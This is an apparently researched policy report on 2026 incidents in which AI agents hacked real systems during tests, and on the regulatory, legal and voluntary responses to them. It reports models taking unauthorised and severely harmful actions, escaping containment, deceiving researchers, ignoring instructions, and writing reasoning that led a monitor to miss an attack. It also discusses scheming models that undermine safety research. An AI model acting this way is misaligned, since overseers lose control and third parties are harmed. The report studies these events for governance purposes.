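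Mythos 5 was the worst case. It kept writing that it was in a simulation, but stronger hints that the internet was real barely changed its behaviour, and it stopped only when given unambiguous proof. In a recreation of the exercise, it took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the recreation really was a simulation. Anthropic also found that one of its new monitoring systems would have missed the original attack, because the model's written reasoning led the system to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

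Anthropic gave METR broader terms than OpenAI had given it. METR can examine records from outside the incident period and interview staff, who may share confidential information. The initial agreement lasts eight weeks and can be extended.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a fifth Claude incident, which happened during a government test. UK AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. Government testers need secure environments as much as companies do.

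### Meta and Google

Meta also said in August that one of its models had hacked a real system before release, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In September The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies, the first known breakout by one of Google's models. Meta and Google both confirmed that the break-ins had happened during tests. Four developers with different models and safety frameworks had thus made the same basic mistake of treating a hacking test as harmless because its targets were supposed to be fictional.

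### Discovery and the duty to report

Every intrusion happened while a company or a government body was training or testing a model, so rules that start at release did not prevent any of them. The time it took to discover them varied widely:

| Incident | Who brought it to light | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 9 days from the first break-in until OpenAI knew |
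| US government websites, summer | OpenAI and Transluce | Public on 25 September |
| OpenAI's second escape, 20 September | OpenAI | 5 days until OpenAI disclosed it |
| First three Claude incidents, from April | Anthropic | Up to about 3 months |
| Early Opus 4.6, January | Anthropic | About 7 months |

California concluded that the Hugging Face attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, and the Claude incidents probably did too, because the known harm was small. The law's clause on models that deceive their developers would be hard to apply to them, because Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. The same tests would apply to a break-in at Meta or Google.

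The European reporting duty is broader but may not cover models that are being tested. OpenAI had announced the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic had announced its first three cases, before the Commission could enforce the duty. OpenAI's later report about the Austrian wiki is the clearest example of an official report in these cases.

The US government depended on AI companies choosing to inform it. When OpenAI decided in August to delay Astra, it "voluntarily informed the administration", according to a White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

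### What the companies' frameworks called for

Safety frameworks mostly respond to what tests show a model can do. OpenAI slowed work on Astra under its framework because of the model's hacking ability, although it said Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. Another model in Astra's family helped take over OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. OpenAI promised to review the Hugging Face attack with its safety committees under the framework after its investigation. By 18 August, it had concluded that it needed an approach that went beyond the current framework.

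Anthropic's framework has no threshold for cyberattacks, so the break-ins did not trigger one. The company stopped its hacking tests voluntarily. When OpenAI paused training that summer, Anthropic did not, arguing that its safeguards already prevented the behaviour that might require a pause (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Three weeks later, it admitted that its pre-release checks had given it no warning of misalignment this severe.

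### Two pauses and a shelved model

OpenAI shut down the family of research models behind the attack by 23 July, apart from one version that it found six days later. It also paused some other training for two weeks. After the September escape, it stopped running its most capable models until it had strengthened its systems. It said that it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to "hit pause" again.

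On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, as Ray reports. It had planned to launch the model in October and present it as a major improvement at working without human help. Gangwar (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests. Withholding a nearly finished product was a real sacrifice, and nobody had ordered OpenAI to make it. But the setback was short, since the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was available by November.

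### Regulators and courts

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the US ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, began an inquiry in the summer. In mid-October it confirmed it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, and CBS News reported that the FTC wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios. Anthropic has said the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

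The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of its general ban on unfair and deceptive practices, but its data security settlements have often required years of outside assessments. A similar settlement could give the federal government a continuing check on a developer without a new law from Congress, though the settlement would probably come long after the events that prompted it.

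Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, went much further on 28 September by seeking a temporary injunction, a court order that applies while a lawsuit is being decided (Walker and Lotz (2026), in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). The order would stop OpenAI from building new models without independent safeguards and keep minors off ChatGPT, according to Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*. Uthmeier argued that OpenAI had admitted it could not regulate its own technology (Perry (2026), in *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*).

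Courts normally grant such an order only if the applicant is likely to win and would otherwise suffer harm that money can't repair. Florida may find this easier to show for children who use ChatGPT than for unreleased models in a research laboratory. The request had not stopped new releases by November, when GPT-6.2 Astra was on sale. Still, it comes closer than any other official response to the incidents to a power to stop development inside a company.

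California's lawsuit and the European Commission's requests for information also remain unresolved. President Trump, whose administration would have to enforce any federal limit, said in late September that because the United States was ahead of China, it would not be "putting on brakes." The White House Accord, from the same month, relies on the companies' agreement.

The United Nations has even less power over developers. In 2025, the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI to publish assessments, such as the one it issued in September 2026. It can inform governments but can't inspect a laboratory or order a company to stop a test.

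### Failure or self-correction

The timeline supports critics who say self-policing failed. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for days without the company knowing, after staff had seen warning signs and let the tests continue. California opened its formal investigation in August, and the EU sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Even an official with the power to stop the tests could not have done so in time, because nobody outside OpenAI knew its agents were escaping.

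There is also a good case that the system corrected itself. OpenAI publicly disclosed its role one day after discovering it. Anthropic then looked for similar problems, found break-ins that the victims had missed, and later published a harsher judgement of its own models than its initial one. In June, OpenAI let a test continue after an alarm about agents probing its network, but in September it stopped running its best models after an agent contacted a chatbot. The law appears to have required few of these disclosures and none of the pauses.

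It is less clear that the models themselves have improved. Transformer reports that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who investigated the attack, was not much reassured by Astra's perfect score on OpenAI's own test of attacks on off-limits targets, because attacks had dropped so suddenly from the previous model. A developer can train a model to avoid the one kind of misbehaviour that embarrassed the company without fixing the underlying cause. UK AISI later found that Astra often attacked other targets in simulations, which gives this concern some support.

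The self-correction also started with a victim that happened to be good at security. Hugging Face noticed the intruder and announced the attack, while the two organisations that Anthropic first reached had noticed nothing. Without Hugging Face's announcement and OpenAI's admission, Anthropic might never have searched for the January break-in. The damage stayed small largely because the agents were looking for the answers to a test. Correcting mistakes afterwards is reasonable for accidents of this size, but it would not help with an irreversible loss of control.

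Companies may also become less willing to disclose incidents voluntarily. Uthmeier used OpenAI's admissions against it, and California is suing over the same attack. Both states have good reason to act on what they learn, but a company that finds a similar break-in next year will know that publishing it risks a lawsuit. If the law doesn't require the company to report the break-in and the victim hasn't noticed, it may keep quiet.

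## The White House Accord and the bills that Congress did not pass

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six AI companies signed a short, voluntary pledge at the White House. It was the administration's main public response to the summer's break-ins. Two senators had proposed binding rules, but in each case a single colleague had stopped the bill.

Trump published the pledge as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, though the signed document is headed "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) points out that "super intelligence" here just means AI. The terms fill one page and the signatures another. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia.

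### Four layers of control

Companies that train and deploy frontier models "should" establish four layers of controls and audits under the accord. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes most of the wording. In outline, the layers are:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment in areas "like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", and ensures that they do not hack or enter systems "in unintended ways".
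2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the people doing this work, receives their reports and makes sure that problems get fixed.

Banks and listed companies have long used a similar structure to control financial risk. Its advantage is that people other than those who run the controls also judge them, and bad news can reach the board without going through the chief executive. At OpenAI, two employees emailed executives about weak monitoring months before the Hugging Face attack, but the tests went ahead. Under the accord, the board committee would receive reports directly from the teams running the controls.

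The first layer also applies "during training and deployment". Many duties in state and European law start when a company releases a model, but the 2026 break-ins happened during training and testing. The accord covers more than those laws do here. It is less clear whether "deployment" includes a company's use of an unreleased model for its own research.

The third layer is weaker than it looks, because an auditor who checks whether controls are operating as intended does not question what the company intended. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had chosen not to monitor every test in which a model could use tools. An auditor might have found that the monitoring worked as designed, and the agents would still have escaped through an unmonitored test. A stricter auditor could cite the first layer and check whether the controls prevented hacking, but the company would have to agree to such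 a broad audit.

Frontier AI still lacks independent standards like those financial auditors apply. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Until those standards exist, auditors will largely check each company against that company's own plans.

The independence of the fourth layer depends on who controls the board. OpenAI and Anthropic already had board safety committees, so for them the accord mostly confirmed existing practice. At Meta, Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes and can replace directors who displease him. Members of a committee there could still embarrass him by resigning, but they would struggle to overrule him.

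### What a broken promise would cost

The accord has no penalties and no named enforcer. It does not require a company to publish its auditor's findings or even name the auditor. None of the four layers has a date. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

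The word "should" in the accord matters less than it might seem, because the signatories committed to the steps whether or not they become law. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes their acknowledgement that it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. A company that ignored the steps would break its commitment, but the accord has no enforcement terms.

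Trump defended self-policing partly by saying that AI models are so complex that it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models". He is partly right, because few people outside the companies can judge a frontier model. But the accord's third layer depends on finding such people. Outsiders with the skills to judge a model for a company's board could also do it for a government.

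Keeping the audit results private also weakens the accord as an agreement between rivals. Anthropic has promised to match its competitors' safeguards under certain conditions, but admits that it often won't know what they are doing. It could find out from independent audits if the companies shared the results. Under the accord, the results go to each company's own board, so a careful company can't use them to check whether the others are keeping up.

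A voluntary promise can still have legal consequences. A signatory that falsely claimed to have an external auditor could face legal action from the FTC, from California under SB 53's ban on misleading statements or, if it is publicly traded, from its investors. But Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with bad actors. Duball notes that he left out the FTC, which has the most obvious authority over a company's broken promises.

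Part of the third layer is also due to become law in Illinois in January 2027, when the state's audit requirement takes effect. Most of the signatories are large enough to be covered if they train models above the compute threshold. If Congress suspended state laws on AI development, as the draft Great American AI Act would, only the accord's promise of an audit might remain.

Microsoft and Amazon, which both build their own models, are not among the six signatories, and neither is any foreign company. Nvidia is an odd inclusion, since its main business is selling the chips the other signatories depend on. It made no commitment in the accord to check what its customers do with the chips.

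### The promises of 2023 and 2024

The companies had made similar promises before. In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to President Biden, which were to last until regulation covered much the same issues. More companies joined later, including Nvidia. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more signed later. All six signatories of the accord had signed the Seoul commitments.

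| | White House, July 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Accord, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First signatories | Seven American companies | Sixteen companies from several countries, including China | Six American companies |
| Outside check | Internal and external testing before release | External evaluations where appropriate | An external audit or evaluation of the controls |
| Publication | A report on each significant new public model | A safety framework, by February 2025 | Not specified |
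| Promise to stop | None | If safeguards can't keep risk below the company's own thresholds | None |
| Penalty | None | None | None |

The accord goes further than its predecessors on outside checks and the role of the board. It is less demanding on publication, and it omits the strictest promise in the Seoul text, which was not to develop or deploy a model if its risks could not be kept below the thresholds. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its general promise to pause is hard to reconcile with that Seoul promise. No government acted, which suggests that by then the signatories had little fear of consequences for breaking the Seoul commitments.

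In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored sixteen companies' public disclosures against the 2023 commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights from theft, with an average of 17 per cent and eleven companies at zero. Because the scores measure disclosure, a company with a low score might have excellent security that it prefers not to describe, but outsiders then can't tell whether it has kept its promise.

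The record on Seoul is better in one respect, because the number of companies with a published safety framework rose from three at the time of the summit to twelve within a year. The promise had a deadline and called for a document that anyone could look for on a company's website, which probably helped. Even so, several signatories missed the deadline. xAI published a draft in February 2025 and finished the document six months later, although it had said it would do so within three.

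It was easier to dispute whether companies had kept promises about particular models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published a detailed account of its safety tests only weeks later. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google, which had described the first release as experimental, replied that it had kept its commitments. No one was in a position to settle the dispute, and the same would be true of a similar dispute about the accord.

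On this record, companies are most likely to keep a promise when it has a deadline and produces something outsiders can see. The accord could have met both conditions for its audits with one more sentence, requiring each company to name its auditor by a certain date and publish a summary of the findings. Journalists and customers could then have checked whether companies had kept the promise.

### Warner's bill and Kennedy's "kill switch"

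By the time the companies signed the accord, the Senate had failed to pass two bills that would have done more. A bill from Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, would have required developers to give the government access to new models 45 days before release and to report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours in urgent cases. Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas, objected. John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, proposed a bill for an AI "kill switch", and Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, stopped it.

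One senator can block a bill this way because a sponsor who wants to pass it quickly asks for unanimous consent, which skips most of the usual debate and voting but fails if any senator objects. The outcome is therefore weak evidence of how many senators supported either bill. The ordinary route through a committee was open in principle, but Cruz and Paul could be obstacles there too. Cruz chairs the Commerce Committee, which handles much of the Senate's technology legislation, and Paul chairs the committee on homeland security and government operations.

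Cruz has argued for years that heavy regulation would slow American companies and help China. In 2025 he introduced a bill that would let AI developers apply for temporary exemptions from federal rules, so a new federal duty conflicts with his approach. Paul is a libertarian who distrusts emergency powers in general. In 2020 he sponsored a bill to remove the president's authority to shut down communications networks, which the bill's supporters called an "internet kill switch".

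Both positions have some merit, but the objections to the bills are mostly reasons to draft them carefully, with exceptions and a court to review any shutdown, rather than reasons to have no bill. A fixed waiting period could delay a model that fixes dangerous faults in its predecessor, unless the law made an exception. It would also burden a company with one product more than it would burden Google. A switch that officials can use to turn off a widely used model is a tempting target for hackers, and a government that dislikes what the model tells people could abuse it.

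OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so Warner's 45-day requirement would have meant giving the government access by 20 July. Astra was still in training then, so OpenAI would have had to hand over an unfinished version or postpone the launch. Officials would have had six weeks to test the model, compared with the three days that Apollo Research got. A bad result would have put pressure on OpenAI, but access alone would not have given officials the power to block the release.

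The reporting deadlines were less ambitious. Warner's ordinary deadline was 30 days, while California already requires reports within 15 days and New York will require them within 72 hours. The incidents that a federal duty covered would have mattered more than its deadline. If it had included break-ins that injured nobody, it would have filled the gap in SB 53 that the Hugging Face attack exposed. But it would have done little about incidents that a company was slow to notice, such as Claude's break-in of January 2026, if the deadline ran from discovery, as California's does.

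Kennedy's idea depends on the switch working when someone needs it, and one reportedly failed when an OpenAI agent escaped in September. A legal duty to have a switch would be much more useful with a duty to test it. The people who control the switch would also have to know that something was wrong, which nobody at OpenAI did during the Hugging Face attack.

The White House was not asking Congress to act. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that on the day of the signing, Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, told reporters that technological advances had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House task force on AI, and that consensus was "elusive". Obsolescence is a reason to keep technical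 details out of a statute, but a much weaker reason to oppose a duty to give testers access or report a break-in, because neither depends on how a particular model works.

Bills that have not passed expire when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027. Warner's and Kennedy's proposals would then need to be reintroduced in the Congress elected in November.

### The Super Intelligence Force

After the signing, Trump said that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", and that he would soon name someone to oversee the agreement after consulting the industry. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) also describes a planned ten-person board. On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", which appears to be the result of these plans. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it,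 and its members include Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

Congress did not create the force and has given it no powers. The force can advise the president and coordinate federal agencies, but it can't subpoena a company, enter a laboratory or fine anyone. If an auditor told a signatory's board that its controls were failing, the accord would not require the board to tell Clayton.

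Its members do have authority in their other jobs. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, including the National Security Agency, which decides which models qualify for voluntary federal testing before release. He also ran the Securities and Exchange Commission from 2017 to 2020, so he knows how private auditors, backed by a regulator, check companies. That experience could be useful if the administration ever wants to strengthen the accord. Choosing an intelligence chief may also keep much of the force's work secret. The administration had not been open about its testing rules either, and on 9 September a group of organisations used ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) to ask Trump to publish them.

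The force's 120-day deadline falls around the start of February 2027, about a month after the new Congress convenes. Congress would therefore have time to act on a recommendation to put the four layers into law. But Trump has kept opposing new federal rules for developers, and a body of his own senior officials is unlikely to press him hard.

The companies' most important safety decisions since then have not depended on the accord. Anthropic, for instance, made its own decision to delay in November. METR is the closest thing to the accord's external evaluator, and it was already reviewing Anthropic's risk reports before the accord. It has mainly assessed how dangerous Anthropic's models and research are, which is different from regularly checking that every control works.

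### Whether an industry can police itself

Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, announced that the companies signing the accord were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called it only "a start". Zuckerberg said it was not "the only thing we will ever do". Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a path towards a self-regulatory standard, but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

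The usual next step on that path is a self-regulatory body, an industry-funded organisation that sets rules for its members. The American securities industry has one called FINRA. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join, and FINRA can fine them or expel them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission supervises FINRA. An AI version could employ specialists at industry salaries and update its standards faster than Congress can amend a law. It could also choose each company's auditor, so that no developer could pick a lenient one.

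Nuclear power offers a closer parallel, because one operator's accident can ruin the whole industry. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and grades them. Chief executives see one another's grades, though the public doesn't, and poor grades can raise a plant's insurance costs. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees gives the institute much of the credit for safer plants. He also describes its failure at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, where it criticised the management for years without much effect. The government's nuclear regulator shut the plant in 1987, after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute's complaints helped to force out the senior managers only after the shutdown.

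After the Bhopal disaster of 1984, American chemical manufacturers adopted a self-regulation programme called Responsible Care, which at first had no outside inspections and no real sanctions. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that members reduced their pollution more slowly than comparable firms outside the programme. One likely reason is that membership improved the reputation of poor performers who had no intention of changing.

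The accord is currently closer to Responsible Care than to the nuclear institute. It provides for outside auditors, which the chemical programme lacked at first, but signatories risk neither expulsion nor higher insurance costs, and no federal regulator can shut down their training runs. The industry already has a body that can write standards, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. The forum publishes guidance and helps members share information about threats, but it does not inspect its members. If members of the forum or a successor agreed to slow down together, they could face antitrust claims, because a president's signature on a pledge does not exempt competitors from the law.

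Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, rejected self-policing after the signing and argued that only strong legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the danger. Victims can sue without waiting for Congress to act or for the companies to consent. OpenAI already faces a class action in San Francisco, which alleges that the Hugging Face attack broke California's computer crime law and that the company is responsible even if its agents acted on their own. If the court agrees, every signatory will have a financial reason to make its four layers work. But damages would depend on the harm that the plaintiffs can prove, and the provable harm from the 2026 break-ins was small.

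## Models used inside the company before release

OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, but California's SB 53 did not prevent it from using the model internally. Any developer can use a model internally for months before customers see it, or never sell it. California requires large developers to report confidentially on the risks of internal use, and New York will require the same from January 2027. Whether the EU's AI Act covers internal use is unsettled. American officials have no routine way to examine a model that only the company's staff can use.

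### Why the strongest models work inside first

A developer has to test a model and add safeguards before selling it, so some delay is unavoidable, and staff can use the model in the meantime. Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release. Anthropic and OpenAI also appear to have used Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 internally before launching them.

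Companies may also have commercial reasons to keep a model to themselves. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the evaluator Apollo Research, notes that AI researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable workers, so a model that can do part of their job may be worth more inside the company than as a product. The first company to automate research improves its models faster, which helps it automate still more and extend its lead. It then has a reason to tell its rivals less and perhaps to sell less of its best work.

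Developers released new models every few months in 2026, partly because they need revenue from customers to pay for their chips. Anthropic, however, paused the general release of new advanced models in November, citing safety. A pause for any reason means that outsiders can examine only older models while staff may be working with newer ones.

The internal version of a model can also be more dangerous than the one customers get. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" versions, which companies use for research and train to comply with any request. Staff may be able to rewrite a model's standing instructions. They can also let it do things on the company's servers that a customer's chatbot can't, such as read and change the company's code, start training runs or call on other models.

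### A misaligned model, and power that grows unseen

Stix and colleagues concentrate on two dangers. The first is that a company automates part of its research with a "scheming" model, one that covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. Such a model might write training code, prepare data or test its successor, and it might even replace the company's safety researchers. It could use that position to pass on its own aims or weaken the research meant to detect them, while gaining access to more computers. The successor would be more capable and so harder to catch, and it might help build the model after that.

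No one has shown that the break-ins of 2026 were of this kind. The models were taking shortcuts on narrow tasks. However, GPT-6.1 Astra reportedly tried to deceive researchers in internal tests. There is more evidence that models can deceive their developers than that they have long-term plans of their own. A model that only makes mistakes could still do harm when used to develop its successor, because it might introduce faults faster than people could review its work.

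The other danger is that a company gains great power without anybody outside noticing. If AI research speeds itself up, one company could control the equivalent of an enormous skilled workforce while its public products still looked ordinary. Stix and colleagues fear that this could disrupt democratic institutions, gradually or abruptly, because governments would have no time to prepare. The company's executives could use such a workforce for hacking, political influence or overwhelming competitors.

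This second scenario assumes that one company gets far ahead and stays there. In 2026, several developers have been close behind one another, staff move between them, and all of them depend on chips that others make. These conditions make secret dominance difficult, but they would matter less if automated research turned a few months' lead into several model generations.

### How much AI research AI already does

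Both dangers depend on how much of the research AI can do, and the companies give different accounts of that. Dario Amodei said in 2025 that AI generated about 90 per cent of the code inside Anthropic, as Kwon and Casper note. Sam Altman set OpenAI the goal of an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a true automated researcher by March 2028.

Google DeepMind gave the most cautious account in October 2026. Decrypt reported that the company found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of model ability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but the company attributed that to more computing power and organisational investment.

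AI can write most of the code without making research much faster, because coding is only part of the work. Suppose coding takes 30 per cent of the time a project needs, and AI makes it ten times faster. The project then takes

0.70 + 0.03 = 0.73

of the original time, so research goes 1/0.73, or 1.37, times as fast. Even instant coding would raise this only to 1/0.70, or 1.43. A larger gain requires AI to choose, run and interpret experiments as well, and then the supply of computing power may become the limit.

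In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. He used the term loosely, to mean AI helping to build its successors rather than runaway acceleration. His remark seems to differ from the October report, but both could be right if progress is getting harder and AI is offsetting the added difficulty, which would keep the index rising at its old rate. The situation may also have changed between the report and the interview. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, since the index and the records behind it belong to the company.

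The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario "AI 2027", moved its forecasts much earlier on 10 November. All the forecasters in its update now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development considerably. Previously, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. That is a narrow basis for a forecast about the whole field, though the leading laboratory may matter most.

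In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter stating that their companies were close to fully automating AI research. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, assessed that claim in August and concluded that rapid progress towards automation has empirical support, but that researchers understand much less about how far automation would accelerate AI or what risks it would bring. The nearest thing to an outside measurement of the acceleration is METR's work at Anthropic, which put it close to a factor of two there, but METR had to rely on the company's private data.

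### The European Union's unsettled wording

On the plainest reading, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models do not apply to an unreleased model. The duties fall on companies that place a model on the EU market, which the Act defines as "the first making available" of a model, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya. A company that lets only its own staff use a model has not obviously made it available to anyone. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 100*, also excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market.

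A second reading starts from Recital 97, one of the explanatory passages that precede the Act's articles. Under this recital, if a company builds its own model into its own AI system and puts that system into service, the model should count as placed on the market. The Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it for the company's "own use". Kwon and Casper argue that this would cover most models that do real work inside a company, because a model isn't much use to staff until they connect it to tools and infrastructure, and doing so creates a system.

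The recital makes an exception for purely internal processes, but frontier models do not seem to qualify. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives three conditions, and a model must meet all of them:

- the internal process is not essential for providing a product or service to others;
- the use does not affect people's rights;
- the model does not pose a systemic risk.

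The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP pose a systemic risk, so the largest models fail the third condition. Recital 97 states that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". But recitals help courts interpret a law and do not create duties by themselves, so a company could argue that the narrower wording of the articles applies.

The company could also rely on two research exemptions. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a developer builds and puts into service for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or enters service. Kwon and Casper think that neither should protect a model that speeds up commercial development. They read the first as covering, for example, models that scientists build to study how models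 go wrong. In their view, the second covers only work done before any use, internal or external.

A company would reply that building the next model is research and development in any ordinary sense. Its case would be weaker if the model also drafted contracts for the legal department, because research would no longer be the model's sole purpose. Pistillo sets out the arguments on both sides and calls the question open.

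Location adds to the uncertainty about whether the Act applies. It can cover organisations in the EU that use an AI system, and systems whose output people use there. A developer that ran a model in the United States for American staff alone could argue fairly convincingly that the Act did not apply, but this would be harder to argue if engineers in its Paris office used the same model.

The European Commission may soon have to decide whether the AI Act covers models used only inside a company. One of the two models that attacked Hugging Face was a prototype that only a few OpenAI staff used, and the AI Office has asked OpenAI about its containment failures. If the Commission accepts that such models are outside the Act, it will mostly see companies' general safety frameworks and reports of serious incidents. Companies must submit the detailed model reports, which contain the test results,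 only when they place a model on the market.

### Confidential summaries in California and New York

SB 53 requires a large developer's published framework to describe how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the people overseeing it. The framework must also describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards before deciding to use a model "extensively internally". Kwon and Casper point out that the law doesn't define "extensively". The word could refer to the number of staff, the length of time or how much the company relies on the results, and for now each company can choose which meaning to use.

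The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. It must do this every three months unless it notifies the office in writing of another "reasonable" schedule. The law gives officials no means of checking the summary against the test data. A company that had made no assessment might have nothing to summarise, although it could then be in breach of its own framework.

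These summaries of internal use are exempt from California's public records law, and only officials with a specific need to know may read them. In AGORA's copy of the statute, the state may pass incident reports and employees' warnings to the federal government and other agencies, but the clause does not mention the summaries. The annual public report that begins in January 2027 covers safety incidents but not the summaries.

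New York's RAISE Act uses nearly the same language. Governor Hochul signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The text of the amended law, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), is stricter than California's on several points:

| Subject | California | New York, from January 2027 |
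|---|---|---|
| Framework | Describes the company's approach | Describes "in detail" how the company handles each subject |
| Reporting less often than every three months | The company specifies a reasonable schedule | The state office must agree |
| Sharing summaries with other agencies | Not mentioned | Allowed |
| Registration | None | Required before developing or operating a frontier model in the state |
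| Further rules | Regulations on equivalent federal reporting standards | The office may add reporting or publication requirements |

The last power may be the most useful, because New York's office could define "extensively" or require more than a summary without waiting for the legislature. Under the registration rule, a developer must name itself, its main owners and its contacts, but it doesn't have to list its models. The specific penalty for failing to register is $1,000 a day, plus any fees owed.

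New York's law is weaker in one respect because it has no whistleblower provisions of its own, as Kwon and Casper note, and employees may be the only people who can reveal a problem with an internal model. It also covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. Illinois's law closely resembles the other two, apart from its independent audit. If that audit tests everything in a company's framework, the auditor could be the first outsider to check what the company does internally.

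Periodic summaries also work less well for models that keep changing. Customers want a stable product, but a company can retrain its internal model every week. If each weekly update made the model 2 per cent better at some research task, it would be about 1.67 times as good after six months (1.02^26). Yet the company could honestly call each update immaterial and never reassess the model.

In September 2025, US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would make developers hand over code, training data and model weights on request. But the bill's main sanction, a ban on deploying noncompliant models, applies only when a model leaves the developer's custody, so it would not stop the developer from using the model internally. Officials would also have to know which developers to ask. Kwon and Casper describe this problem as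 circular, since regulators need information about a company's models to establish that the law covers the company, but can demand that information only after they have established this.

### Six months of use and no release

Suppose a company with offices in San Francisco, New York and Paris trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. It has more than $500 million in revenue and has signed the White House Accord. On 1 February 2027 it gives the model to its researchers, who let it write code and run experiments for the next model. On 31 July it retires the model without ever having offered it to a customer. The company's duties, and the first moment an outsider would learn of the model, would be roughly as follows:

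| Regime | What the company must do | When an outsider first learns of the model |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Cover internal use in its published framework and summarise any assessment of the risk for the state | State officials by about 1 May, or as late as February 2028 if the company reports yearly |
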